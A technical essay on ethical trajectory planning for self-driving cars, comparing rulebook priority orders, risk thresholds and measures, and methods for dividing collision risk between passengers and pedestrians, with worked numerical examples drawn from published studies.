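The choice of measure matters as soon as the car has to break the rule. If the speed limit is 45 km/h, a car might overtake by spending 10 seconds above the limit with a peak of 50 km/h, or 4 seconds above it with a peak of 65 km/h. A yes-or-no measure gives both manoeuvres a 1. Counting the seconds favours the 4-second manoeuvre. Censi and colleagues also suggest multiplying the seconds by the largest excess over the limit. This gives 50 for the 10-second manoeuvre and 80 for the 4-second one, so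 it favours the 10-second manoeuvre.

A rulebook is a finite set of such rules with a priority order. One rule can rank above another, the two can rank equally, or they can be left unranked relative to each other. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, *x* violates some higher-ranked rule less than *y* does. A worse score on one rule is therefore acceptable only if a better score on a more important rule makes up for it. If all the rules are in a single ranking with no ties, this condition gives the lexicographic order.

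Censi and colleagues prove that the comparisons can't form a cycle, with *x* better than *y*, *y* better than *z* and *z* better than *x*. If they could, there might be no best trajectory.

### Passing an obstacle

In the main example, a car with an obstacle in its lane has four possible trajectories, and there are four rules for scoring them. For simplicity, three of the rules allow only scores of 0 or 1.

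| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: is blocked by the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| *b*: passes within the lane, too close | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| *c*: crosses the lane boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| *d*: crosses the boundary on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

Blockage has the highest priority and length the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance lie between them, and the rulebook doesn't rank one against the other.

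Trajectory *b* is better than *a*. It is longer, but blockage ranks above length and *b* isn't blocked. Trajectory *d* is also better than *a* for the same reason, even though it crosses the lane boundary. Between *c* and *d*, only the length differs, so *c* is better. But *b* and *c* are not comparable. Each violates a rule that the other obeys, and they tie on blockage, the only rule above those two, so the planner may pick either.

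The car's choice depends on which of the two unranked rules, lane keeping or clearance, is put first. If lane keeping comes first, the order from best to worst is *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*, and the car squeezes past within its lane. If clearance comes first, the order is *c*, *d*, *b*, *a*, and the car moves over. Censi and colleagues swapped the two rules in an experiment on nuTonomy's research platform, a Renault Zoe. The planner produced both results for a stationary vehicle.

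If the van is simply parked, the choice between the two versions affects only how tidily the car drives. If somebody is unloading it, putting lane keeping first means the car passes close to that person to avoid crossing a painted line. Both versions also treat being blocked as the worst outcome, so the car would never wait a few seconds for the person to finish. Counting only the time blocked beyond a reasonable wait would correct this, as would a separate rule for clearance to people that takes priority over avoiding blockage.

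Engineers can extend a rulebook in three ways without reversing any of its strict preferences: they can rank two rules that had no order between them, merge rules of equal rank into one score, or add a new rule at the bottom. Adding a rule higher up can reverse existing preferences. An authority could therefore fix the top of the ranking and let each manufacturer fill in the rest.

Merging rules of equal rank brings back weights. In another of nuTonomy's experiments, the car had to change lanes near a junction, and the team added the penalty for changing late to a constant times the penalty for turning sharply. Changing the constant changed the car's path. A rulebook allows such weights only between rules of equal rank, so comfort can be weighed against smoothness, but no gain in comfort, however large, can outweigh a collision.

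The company's production code had about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including minor ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups. They put human safety at the top and considered the order of the other groups open to discussion.

### Measuring harm, and ranking by blame

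Censi and colleagues propose measuring harm to people by the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so in the example with the pedestrian 7 metres ahead, hitting her at 5.7 m/s transfers 22 per cent as much energy as hitting her at 12 m/s. The planner therefore brakes even though it can't prevent the collision.

Energy is an imperfect measure of injury, though. If a person ends up moving at the car's speed *v*, the energy transferred is ½*mv*², where *m* is the person's mass. At 5 m/s, this is 1,000 joules for an 80-kilogram adult and 250 joules for a 20-kilogram child. Read literally, the rule would treat hitting the child as a quarter as bad as hitting the adult. Later work on rulebooks uses the squared speed of the collision, which doesn't depend on the person's mass but still doesn't measure how badly the person is hurt.

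In the simpler of two further examples, the car can't stop before an obstacle but can avoid it by crossing a double solid line into an empty lane. Avoiding collisions ranks above respecting the line, so the car crosses. DriveMCP ranks legal compliance first, which could produce the opposite result.

In the other example, the opposite lane contains an oncoming vehicle, so both options end in a collision. Censi and colleagues split the collision rule in two and give avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding those that somebody else causes. The car therefore stays in its lane and hits what is in front of it. They say this captures the idea of responsibility in RSS.

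They also ran this case on the Renault platform. They gave the planner false data showing two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and moving towards the car at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s². When the planner counted all collisions equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane because the longer path gave it more distance to slow down. When the planner ranked fault first, the car stayed in its lane, which meant a faster impact. On these figures, it would hit the vehicle ahead at about 4.1 m/s, or about 3.8 m/s with an extra half metre of braking distance.

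A reasonable argument for this ranking is that swerving would transfer the danger to the oncoming driver, who had no part in creating it. But the difference in speed was small here, and the ranking sets no limit on that difference. Suppose the car can either scrape an oncoming vehicle at 1 m/s and be at fault, or hit a pedestrian at 8 m/s and not be at fault, because the pedestrian ran into the road. With only these two collision rules, the car hits the pedestrian.

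A harm rule ranked above both would prevent that, if it counted harm to everyone regardless of fault. Blame would then decide only between collisions that the rule scores as equally harmful. The harm rule would probably also have reversed the result of the nuTonomy experiment, since the swerve led to the slower impact. So a hierarchy that puts human safety first agrees with one that prefers blameless collisions only if the engineers define "safety" by fault, which seems a poor definition from the point of view of the person who is hit.

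### Finding the best trajectory

A planner can apply these orders through minimum-violation planning, which searches for the trajectory that breaks the rules least, in order of priority. The search usually runs on a graph whose points are possible states of the car, such as a position and speed. Each connection is a short movement with a list of violations, one number per rule. The program extends partial paths from the car's current state and adds up the lists. When two paths reach the same point, it discards the worse one. It can do this without missing a better trajectory because any continuation would add the same violations to both.

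With a complete ranking, one list of totals is best at each point, and the search is not much harder than finding the shortest route. Leaving rules unranked requires more computation. If lane keeping and clearance are not ranked against each other and the car passes ten parked vans, it can cross the line or squeeze past at each one, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. In the worst case, none of them is better than any other, and the program has to keep them all.

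*Formal Specification and Control Synthesis of Autonomous Robots using Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Frazzoli, *IEEE Transactions on Robotics*, 2026) addresses planning with general rulebooks. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) describes two of that paper's results. The first is that rulebooks include many established planning methods as special cases, at least when outcomes are certain. The second is that engineers can always turn a rulebook into a complete ranking without contradicting any of its preferences, so the best trajectory under the complete ranking is also a best one under the original rulebook. Because a car needs only one trajectory, it can use a complete ranking to avoid much of the difficulty of unranked rules, but someone has to choose that ranking.

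Finding all the best trajectories remains slow. Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks*, compared the exact method from the *Transactions* paper with their own program, RA*pex, which groups paths with similar scores and keeps one path from each group. On a road map with 321,270 points and four objectives, the exact method didn't finish any test within five minutes on a laptop, while RA*pex finished all but the three largest tests, even with its tolerance set to zero. On the largest random graphs with three objectives, RA*pex was more than a hundred times faster than the exact method.

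RA*pex took less than 5 seconds for searches that explored up to 100,000 points, and about a minute for those that explored up to a million. This is fast enough to plan a route before setting off, but far too slow to react to a pedestrian who steps out, because a car at 12 m/s covers 60 metres in 5 seconds. A search over only the next few seconds of driving would use a much smaller graph, though, so it could be faster.

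Engineers would do well to set the tolerance to zero when the top rule concerns people. At a tolerance of 100 per cent, a path that scores 1.9 on that rule can replace one that scores 1, so the program could return the more dangerous of two paths that both carry some danger. It won't substitute a collision for a clear road, because the tolerance is a percentage and a path that scores zero can be replaced only by another that scores zero.

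### A benchmark with a ranking

Ranked rules can also be used to judge a planner that doesn't use them. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark based on prioritised objectives such as avoiding collisions, obeying traffic rules and making progress. It combines a rulebook with a compact set of simulated scenarios, including near-accidents. The scenarios are written in Scenic, a language that can vary their details at random, and a search program looks for versions in which the driving system fails. The benchmark scores collisions separately from lack of progress, whereas an average over all objectives could let smooth driving compensate for hitting someone.

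The team used the benchmark to find failures in the driving systems it tested, and found that the benchmark's rules and rankings align well with human driving judgments. That agreement makes the scores easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that the ranking protects pedestrians, since people consider it normal to drive past parked cars too fast to stop for a child if one steps out.

*Falsification of Driving Systems*, part of the documentation for the ScenicRules benchmark, provides one rulebook for scenarios with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, and another for scenarios without them. This split is convenient in simulation because whoever writes the scenario knows who is in it. On a street, a car that switched between the rulebooks would use the wrong one whenever it failed to detect a pedestrian.

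### The car that never moves

The strict ranking that protects the pedestrian at the roadside would also keep the car parked whenever people are nearby, because driving more slowly always reduces the risk to them. If the chance that someone steps out is fixed and harm grows with the square of speed, halving the speed from 12 to 6 m/s cuts the risk to a quarter, and slowing to 1 m/s cuts it to 1/144 of its original value. Any lower speed is safer still. If reducing pedestrian risk outranks everything else, no two speeds tie, so the rules on progress and comfort never affect the planner's choice.

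The original rulebooks partly avoid this because they score complete outcomes. On almost every trip, nobody is hit, so nearly all outcomes tie at zero harm and the lower rules determine the choice. But a car has to choose before the outcome occurs. Once it scores probable harm instead of actual harm, its options no longer tie, so the lower rules no longer affect the choice.

Ignoring small differences in the top rule can make a planner's rankings circular. Suppose the planner disregards any difference in risk below 10 per cent and then picks the faster option. Trajectory *A* has a risk of 100 in a billion and takes 20 seconds, *B* has 108 and takes 15, and *C* has 116 and takes 10. The planner ranks *B* above *A*, because *B* is faster and only 8 per cent riskier. It ranks *C* above *B* for the same reason. But *C* is 16 per cent riskier than *A*, so the planner ranks *A* above *C*. Muhammetkulyyev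 and colleagues found a related inconsistency when they considered ignoring small differences in a higher rule, and chose another definition for their search.

### Setting an acceptable level of risk

A fixed threshold avoids the circle. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives each rule a threshold *γ* and a "risk measure" *ρ*, which turns the range of possible violations into a single number. A trajectory's score on that rule is max(*ρ* − *γ*, 0), the amount by which its risk exceeds the threshold. All trajectories at or below the threshold tie at zero and are ranked by the lower-priority rules. A trajectory's score doesn't depend on the alternatives, so the comparisons stay consistent.

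In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is driving at 15 m/s towards a group of people on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Some of them might step into the road, and more do so if the car slows down, because they think it is letting them cross. The measure of violation is the squared collision speed. Multiplying it by the probability of a collision gives the expected violation, which is close to the usual definition of risk as probability times severity.

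| Trajectory | Chance that someone steps out | Squared collision speed if so | Expected violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slow gently, at 1 m/s² | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brake to a stop, at 4.5 m/s² | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Keep speed but move over 1 metre | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

Avoiding collisions ranks above lane keeping, which ranks above traffic flow and comfort. If every threshold is zero, stopping and moving over tie on collisions, and the car stops because that keeps it in its lane. The result is a full stop for people on a pavement, as predicted in the objection. If the rulebook allows a 1-metre deviation from the lane, the car moves over instead. If the collision threshold is 0.25, keeping speed becomes acceptable, and the car does so because that breaks no other rule.

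Thresholds let the car drive, but a small change in a threshold can change the result abruptly. With a collision threshold of 0.2, the car still stops, and with 0.25 it passes the group at full speed. The probabilities are invented, and any real estimate of how often people step off a pavement would be uncertain by far more than 0.05.

The risk measure matters as much as the threshold. One option, value at risk, is the level of violation that outcomes stay below with a chosen probability. If that probability is 99.9 per cent, keeping speed scores zero because it leads to a collision in only one case out of 1,000, and the severity of that collision doesn't count. At that rate, a car that passed 100 such groups a day would hit someone every ten days on average.

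Judging trajectories by their worst case can have a perverse result here, although it sounds more cautious. With a threshold between 175 and 225, slowing gently is acceptable and keeping speed is not, so the car slows gently. That option has the highest expected violation of the four, nearly eight times that of keeping speed, because more people step out when the car slows gently, and the worst case doesn't account for this. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, includes both likelihood and severity. Over the worst 1 per cent, it is 22.5 for keeping speed and 175 for slowing gently. CVaR seems the better choice for injuries, although it also depends on the share that engineers select.

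### Thresholds in a moving car

Such measures take a lot of computing. For a simulated motorway merge, Wongpiromsarn ranked avoiding collisions first, then sparing the vehicle behind from hard braking, then headway (the time gap to other vehicles), and finally comfort. The program describes each possible merge by eight numbers and divides the range of possibilities into boxes. It calculates the risk at the centre of a box and uses a limit on how quickly risk can change to bound the risk everywhere else in the box. It discards boxes that can't contain the best option for the current rule and evaluates the rest under the next rule in the ranking.

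The initial trajectory, which ignored other vehicles, exceeded the threshold for the rear vehicle's braking by 0.28 m/s² and the comfort threshold by 0.60. Within 22 milliseconds, the program found a trajectory that met the thresholds for collisions, braking and headway and exceeded only the comfort threshold, by 0.40. The time limit was 50 milliseconds, which would allow 20 plans a second.

That time excludes calculating the risks. The program needed about 370 risk evaluations per plan, each using 200 simulated versions of the other drivers' behaviour, or about 74,000 simulations. Wongpiromsarn notes that a neural network usually replaces these simulations in practice, but the program's guarantees don't yet cover that network's errors. The demonstration makes ranked planning with thresholds look feasible in real time, if the car can get accurate risk estimates quickly enough. It didn't involve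 pedestrians, whose movements are harder to predict than those of cars in a lane.

The chosen thresholds were also looser than the names of the rules suggest. The collision rule allowed vehicles to overlap by up to 1.5 centimetres, averaged over the worst 5 per cent of simulations (10 out of 200). A trajectory with a 15-centimetre overlap in one simulation and none in the others would therefore still count as satisfying the rule.

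### What a threshold leaves undecided

Choosing a risk threshold, like choosing weights, means deciding how much delay a reduction in risk is worth. With a threshold, somebody decides this once, in advance, and can publish the number. The car then cannot exceed the limit to save time, however much, if it has a way to stay below it. With weights, a longer queue or a new comfort penalty can change how much risk the car accepts from one street to the next.

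Even when the risk of each encounter is limited, the total harm across a fleet can be large. Suppose each car in a fleet of 3,000 passes 200 pedestrians a day, with a one in ten million chance of hitting each of them. The fleet then makes 600,000 passes a day and hits someone about every 17 days. Engineers therefore have to derive the limit for a single pass from an acceptable total for the fleet, and lower it as the fleet grows.

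The original objection applies again on crowded streets. If no moving trajectory gets below the threshold, for example in a crowd leaving a stadium, the car stops until the crowd thins out. That may be right for a few minutes. If it happens every evening outside the same station, either the route or the threshold is wrong.

Thresholds also remove any reason to be safer than required. Suppose the limit is 1 unit of risk, and the car can pass a cyclist with a risk of 0.8 in 4 seconds or 0.2 in 4.1 seconds. Both passes are within the limit, so if time is the next priority, the car takes the riskier one to save a tenth of a second. Engineers can correct this by adding a lower-priority rule that minimizes a weighted sum of the remaining risk, delay and discomfort. If each unit of risk adds 10 points and each second adds 1, the riskier pass scores 8 + 4 = 12 and the safer one 2 + 4.1 = 6.1, so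 the car takes the safer one. The threshold still keeps the car from exceeding a risk of 1 to save time, and the weights keep it from waiting a minute to eliminate the last 0.2.

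## Dividing risk between passengers and pedestrians

Engineers have to decide how much each person's risk counts, whether they cap risk or weigh it against other goals. A car that moves half a metre away from a cyclist may move half a metre closer to a lorry, which makes the cyclist safer and the passengers less safe. A planner can weigh this trade-off only if it estimates the probability and severity of harm separately for each person.

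### The chance of a collision

Prediction software usually estimates a range of possible positions for a pedestrian instead of a single future path. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) uses a neural network that puts a two-dimensional bell curve around each road user's most likely path. For each moment of a planned trajectory, the software calculates how much of the curve overlaps the car, allowing for the size and shape of the car and the road user.

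In a one-dimensional example, a pedestrian is walking along the edge of the road, and the standard deviation of her sideways position when the car reaches her is 0.5 metres. If the car passes 1 metre from her expected position, she would have to be at least two standard deviations closer to the car than expected to be hit, which has a probability of 2.3 per cent. At 1.5 metres, she would have to be at least three standard deviations closer, which has a probability of 0.13 per cent, so moving the car over by half a metre makes a collision about 17 times less likely.

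The planner then combines the risks at each moment into one number for the whole trajectory. Adding them up would count the same encounter several times, so Geisslinger and colleagues take the highest value. If the collision probability is 1, 3 and 2 per cent at three successive moments, they use 3 per cent. The true probability is between 3 and 6 per cent, so their method can underestimate risk but won't overstate it by double counting.

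### Who absorbs the impact

Crash researchers commonly measure severity by how much a collision changes a person's velocity, written Δ*v*. If a car of mass *m* hits something of mass *M* at a relative speed *u*, and the two then move together, the car's velocity changes by *uM*/(*m* + *M*) and the other party's by *um*/(*m* + *M*). The lighter party's velocity therefore changes more.

When an 1,800-kilogram car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 10 m/s (22 mph), the pedestrian's velocity changes by 9.6 m/s and the passengers' by 0.4 m/s. If the car hits a stationary car of the same weight, each car's velocity changes by 5 m/s. If it hits a stationary 18-tonne lorry, the velocity of the car's passengers changes by 9.1 m/s.

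Geisslinger and colleagues convert Δ*v* into a harm score *H* between 0 and 1:

*H* = 1/(1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*ₐ))

The constants were fitted to American crash reports, with one curve for people inside vehicles and another for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The term *c*ₐ depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. The score is the probability of at least one serious injury, defined as grade 3 or above on a medical scale from 0 to 6. Age and sex were deliberately left out of the model, in line with the ethics guidelines that rule out weighting people by personal traits.

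*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) lists the changes in velocity at which the risk of severe injury becomes substantial, typically 10 per cent. For belted people in the front seats the figure is 7.78 m/s in a frontal crash, and for pedestrians it is 6.94 m/s on a slightly different injury scale. Passengers and pedestrians reach these similar thresholds at very different car speeds. With the masses above, a pedestrian reaches hers when the car hits her at 7.2 m/s (16 mph), while the car's passengers reach theirs when it hits an identical stationary car at 15.6 m/s (35 mph).

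### Shifting risk in ordinary driving

Speed and clearance change these risks long before an emergency. The table below continues the example of the pedestrian at the edge of the road, with *c*₀ = 5, *c*₁ = 0.4 and *c*ₐ = 0. The constants are invented, but they give a risk of about 10 per cent at the pedestrian threshold. For simplicity, the pedestrian takes on the car's full speed in a collision.

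| Passing speed | Serious injuries per 100,000 passes at 1 metre | At 1.5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s (27 mph) | 1,024 | 61 |
| 6 m/s (13 mph) | 157 | 9 |

The absolute numbers are far too high for a real street, because people walking beside traffic keep a much straighter path than assumed here. The ratios are more informative. Halving the speed cuts the pedestrian's risk to less than a sixth, and an extra half metre of clearance cuts it to about a seventeenth. The lower speed delays the passengers by a few seconds, and the extra clearance exposes them to any risk on the other side of the lane.

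*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car between a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right increases the cyclist's risk, and moving left increases the passengers' risk, since their car is much lighter than the lorry. A manufacturer whose customers prefer cars that protect their occupants has an incentive to move right. Nobody would notice this from a single journey, but across a fleet it could mean fewer crashes with lorries, while crashes with cyclists fell more slowly or increased.

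### Three manoeuvres and no single fair answer

Suppose a car carrying one passenger has three ways of getting past a pedestrian, and the planner has estimated the risk of each option to the passenger and to the pedestrian on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Manoeuvre | Pedestrian's risk | Passenger's risk | Total | Higher of the two | Total with the pedestrian counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.050 | 0.005 | **0.055** | 0.050 | 0.105 |
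| B | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.060 | **0.030** | 0.090 |
| C | 0.010 | 0.048 | 0.058 | 0.048 | **0.068** |

The utilitarian rule is to minimise total risk, which means choosing A. Over many such encounters, this injures the fewest people if the estimates are right, but under A the pedestrian bears ten times the passenger's risk.

Giving priority to whoever is worst off leads to B, since nobody then faces more than 0.030. This rule comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities are acceptable only if they also benefit the people who have the least. Counting the pedestrian's risk twice leads to C. The harm score already includes her greater fragility, so fragility can't justify the extra weight. Engineers would need another reason, such as that she never agreed to share the road with this car.

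Choosing the option with the most equal risks also leads to B, where the two risks are identical, but equality is a poor rule on its own. If the car had a fourth option with risks of 0.020 for the pedestrian and 0.005 for the passenger, both people would be safer than under B, yet a planner that used only the equality rule would still choose B.

A ceiling on individual risk excludes options but doesn't rank those that remain. With a ceiling of 0.045, only B is acceptable. With a ceiling of 0.049, C is also acceptable, and choosing by total risk favors C over B. A ceiling of 0.050 or more also allows A, which has the lowest total risk.

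The last principle, responsibility, gives less weight to the risk faced by someone who created the danger. If the pedestrian stepped out illegally and the planner halves her weight, A has an even clearer lead, with a total of 0.030 against 0.045 for B and 0.053 for C. Applying both the doubling and the halving gives the plain total again.

A planner that only adds weighted risks will never choose B, the even split, whatever weight it gives the pedestrian's risk. Below a weight of about 1.08, A has the lowest total, and above it C does. Choosing B requires a rule that protects the worst-off person, equalises risk or caps it. *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (de Moura, Chatila and colleagues, 2020) likewise proposes Rawlsian, utilitarian and egalitarian policies, which can lead to different behaviour in the same dilemma.

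The example also assumes that somebody is in the car, but the robotaxis in the San Francisco crash and the January school-bus case were empty. With no passenger to protect, C is best under all of these rules, except that a large enough discount for responsibility could produce a tie.

### Combining the principles in one planner

Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) combined all five principles in a single planner, which they described in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. At each time step, the software generates many trajectories, estimates every road user's risk under each one and checks whether any risk exceeds a maximum acceptable level. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed that level, the car stays behind. The planner may choose a trajectory above the maximum only when no better one exists.

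Among valid trajectories, the software adds costs for risk, comfort and progress and picks the lowest sum. If none is valid, it ignores comfort and progress and minimises the risk cost alone:

*J* = *w*_B *J*_B + *w*_E *J*_E + *w*_M *J*_M − *w*_B *J*_R

Here *J*_B is the average risk of everyone in the scene, *J*_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of people, *J*_M represents the worst-off, and *J*_R is the discount for responsibility. The weights *w* determine how much each principle counts. For manoeuvres A, B and C, *J*_B is 0.0275, 0.030 and 0.029, and *J*_E is 0.045, 0 and 0.038. With equal weights, the two terms sum to 0.0725 for A, 0.030 for B and 0.067 for C, so B has by far the lowest total.

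Unlike the rule in the example, the worst-off term depends on the greatest harm anyone could suffer, regardless of how likely that harm is. Suppose A gives the pedestrian a 20 per cent chance of a collision with a harm of 0.25, and C gives her a 2 per cent chance of one with a harm of 0.5. Her risks are still 0.050 and 0.010, but if the passenger's possible harm is lower than hers, the worst-off term favours A because the possible collision is milder. The planner raises this harm to a power *γ* of at least 1, which keeps very unlikely collisions from dominating the sum. At a power of 4, 0.25 becomes 0.004 and 0.5 becomes 0.06.

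The team compared the ethical planner with a "selfish" planner, which minimised only the risk to the self-driving car, and a "standard" planner, which didn't consider risk at all. It tested them in 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations. The scenarios covered urban, rural and motorway driving in places including the United States, Europe and China. Some recreated recorded traffic, and others were handcrafted to be dangerous. The team gave the ethical planner's principles equal weights but left out responsibility, because the simulated road users moved along fixed paths and didn't respond to the car.

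Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the comparison covers the 100 highest values for each group. Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone compared with the standard planner. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner slightly increased the risk to the car's occupants and greatly reduced the risk to other people, especially pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. The risk to vulnerable road users fell by more than the occupants' risk rose, but it was still the highest of any group.

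In the simulated crashes, however, total harm to vulnerable road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this discrepancy between calculated risk and simulated harm to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. Both explanations are plausible, but inaccuracies in the risk model are a problem for the planner as well as the evaluation. The study gives good evidence that the software redistributes the risk it calculates, but much less evidence that fewer pedestrians would be hurt.

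### Risk from the other person's position

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that a planner should also account for what other people can anticipate. When a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its planner has the car's exact path, but the other driver doesn't know where the car will go next. Cutting in may therefore seem dangerous to her even when the planner rates it as safe.

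They criticise the Munich planner for treating risk as the same from both positions. This seems unfair as regards severity, since the planner calculates Δ*v* separately for each party and uses a separate injury curve for unprotected people. However, it does not estimate how uncertain others are about the car's movements, and this estimate is the new study's main addition.

The study compares three ways of scoring risk. An egoistic planner minimises the risk as estimated from the car's position, an altruistic one minimises it as estimated from everybody else's, and a collective one minimises the average of the two. All three also try to keep to the route and a target speed. The team ran them in 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where traffic merges and 65 based on recordings from an American motorway. Because models of what other people expect are still rudimentary, the team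 set the uncertainty about those expectations by hand to low, moderate or high. The egoistic planner ignores this uncertainty, so each scenario needed one run for it and three for each of the other two planners, making 4,781 runs.

Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one increased the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and reduced every other road user's risk by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The study also measured combined risk, which can't be worked out from these percentages without knowing how much risk each party started with. Under the collective planner, both the average and the peak combined risk were as low as or lower than under the egoistic one, and the difference was largest when others could predict the car well.

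The altruistic planner, which disregards the car's passengers, did worst on combined risk. Compared with the collective planner, it put the self-driving car in much more danger and didn't consistently make others safer. At the T-junctions, it even kept a shorter average distance to the nearest vehicle (3.6 to 4 metres) than the egoistic planner did (4.1 metres).

The collective planner didn't lose much time, either. At the T-junctions it covered about 52 metres on average, within 1.2 per cent of the egoistic planner's distance. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when uncertainty was low, but slowed down and took a larger gap behind the next car when uncertainty was moderate or high. This seems sensible, provided the car judges correctly how well others can predict it. An overconfident car would drive more assertively in situations where its behaviour surprises people.

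The study is less informative about pedestrians because it gives no separate results for them and its scenarios mainly involve vehicles turning, merging and following lanes. Its severity model uses kinetic energy and the parts of the vehicles that collide. The team also had to simplify how the model treats speed from the other party's position. In a model that included pedestrians' fragility, shifting risk slightly towards the car might protect them even more, but these figures are not enough to establish that.

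Another objection is that some of the principles combined in the Munich planner are taken out of context and can directly oppose each other. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) argue this in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, according to Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary. Of the three manoeuvres, for example, choosing the lowest total leads to A, while equality leads to B. Adding the principles together always produces a choice, but people who disagree about the ethics will then disagree about the weights, for which Geisslinger and colleagues propose no final values.

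### Claims, valences and profiles

Ethical Valence Theory, which Evans and colleagues set out in 2020, gives each person near the car a claim to safety rather than adding up everyone's risk. The worse that person's injury would be, the stronger the claim. A "valence" adds weight to the claim for reasons of public acceptability, for example if the person is a vulnerable road user. A "moral profile" then determines how the car resolves conflicts between its passengers and people outside.

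Evans and colleagues describe two profiles. Under *risk-averse altruism*, the car protects the person with the highest valence unless doing so risks severe injury to its passengers. Under *threshold egoism*, it protects its passengers unless doing so risks severe injury to someone with a higher valence.

They work through a case in which a car can't stop and must hit an oncoming car on the left, a child pedestrian straight ahead or a wall on the right. The child has the highest valence. (This illustrative ranking uses age, which Germany's ethics commission rules out.)

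| Car's initial speed | Change in velocity: child if struck / passengers at the wall | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (34 mph) | 14.1 / 14.2 m/s | Hits the child | Hits the wall |
| 7.5 m/s (17 mph) | 5.6 / 6.1 m/s | Hits the wall | Hits the child |

At the higher speed, the "altruistic" car hits the child and the "egoistic" car doesn't, so anyone choosing a profile by name would get the opposite of what they expected in the most serious cases. The altruistic profile no longer favors the child because the wall would severely injure the passengers, and the egoistic profile no longer favors the passengers because the collision would severely injure the child. At the lower speed, both impacts are below the severe threshold, and each profile behaves as its name suggests.

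The harm scores in this example are also crude. At the higher speed, the child scores 15.7 and the passengers hitting the wall score 15.8, so the protection of the car's body and seat belts makes almost no difference to the scores. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their constant for vulnerability is imperfect and needs better crash data.

*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory from unavoidable collisions to everyday driving. The planner already penalizes moving closer to other people, and the extended theory multiplies that penalty by a weight based on their valence. The car therefore slows down or keeps a greater distance when it is near someone with a stronger claim than its passengers. This is a clear improvement because a car makes thousands of these everyday decisions for every dilemma it faces.

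The 2023 version also includes a Rawlsian rule for unavoidable collisions, which minimises the greatest expected harm as long as nobody else's exceeds a danger threshold. The car must still obey traffic law, whereas the 2020 version gave avoiding harm priority over the law in a dilemma. Putting the law first prevents a car from mounting the pavement to save itself, but, like DriveMCP's law-first ranking, it also prevents the car from crossing a solid line when that is the only way to avoid a pedestrian. A specific ban on driving on the pavement would avoid that drawback.

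This theory makes it easier than a weighted total does to state who has priority and when, but it is less sensitive to differences of degree. The Munich planner's mixture therefore looks more suitable for everyday driving, with the valence approach's danger threshold as a useful safeguard.

### Small errors in the estimates

All of these methods depend on estimates that can easily be wrong. In the three-manoeuvre example, suppose the planner underestimates each of the pedestrian's risks by 10 per cent. C has the lowest total with the correct values, but the planner still chooses A, which exposes the pedestrian to about five times as much risk as C.

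The worst-off rule is less sensitive to errors in the estimates here. One of the risks in B would have to be 60 per cent higher than estimated, with the others unchanged, before C became the better choice. This won't hold for every set of options, but it is a reason to check whether an error of a few per cent in an estimate would change the recommendation, and to choose a more even split if it would.

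Harm estimates can easily be off by more than 10 per cent. Evans and colleagues note that the crash data come from a small number of countries, that minor crashes often go unreported, and that investigators have to estimate impact speeds afterwards. The shape of the car's front and the pedestrian's age also considerably affect the harm. Excluding age from a model treats everyone equally in one sense, but it underestimates the danger to older people, who are more likely to die from the same impact.

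Collision probabilities may be even less reliable. For a pedestrian at a normal distance, they come from the far edges of the bell curve, where there is little data. A curve based on ordinary walking doesn't necessarily describe someone who stumbles or runs after a dog.

The Munich planner also accounts only for uncertainty about where people will go, not for errors in what the sensors have detected. In Tempe, Uber's software at times classified the woman with the bicycle as a vehicle. A risk model using that label would have applied the injury curve for people protected by a car body and underestimated the harm to her, even if it had predicted her path correctly.

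### Discounting the jaywalker

Geisslinger and colleagues argue that giving less weight to people who cause a danger seems fairer to those who follow the rules, and may discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of self-driving cars knowing the cars will stop. The planner determines responsibility partly by calculating everywhere a person could legally go. A person may be responsible for a collision that would happen outside that area. Whoever is behind in a rear-end crash also bears responsibility, and motor vehicles always carry a small share because their mass makes them dangerous.

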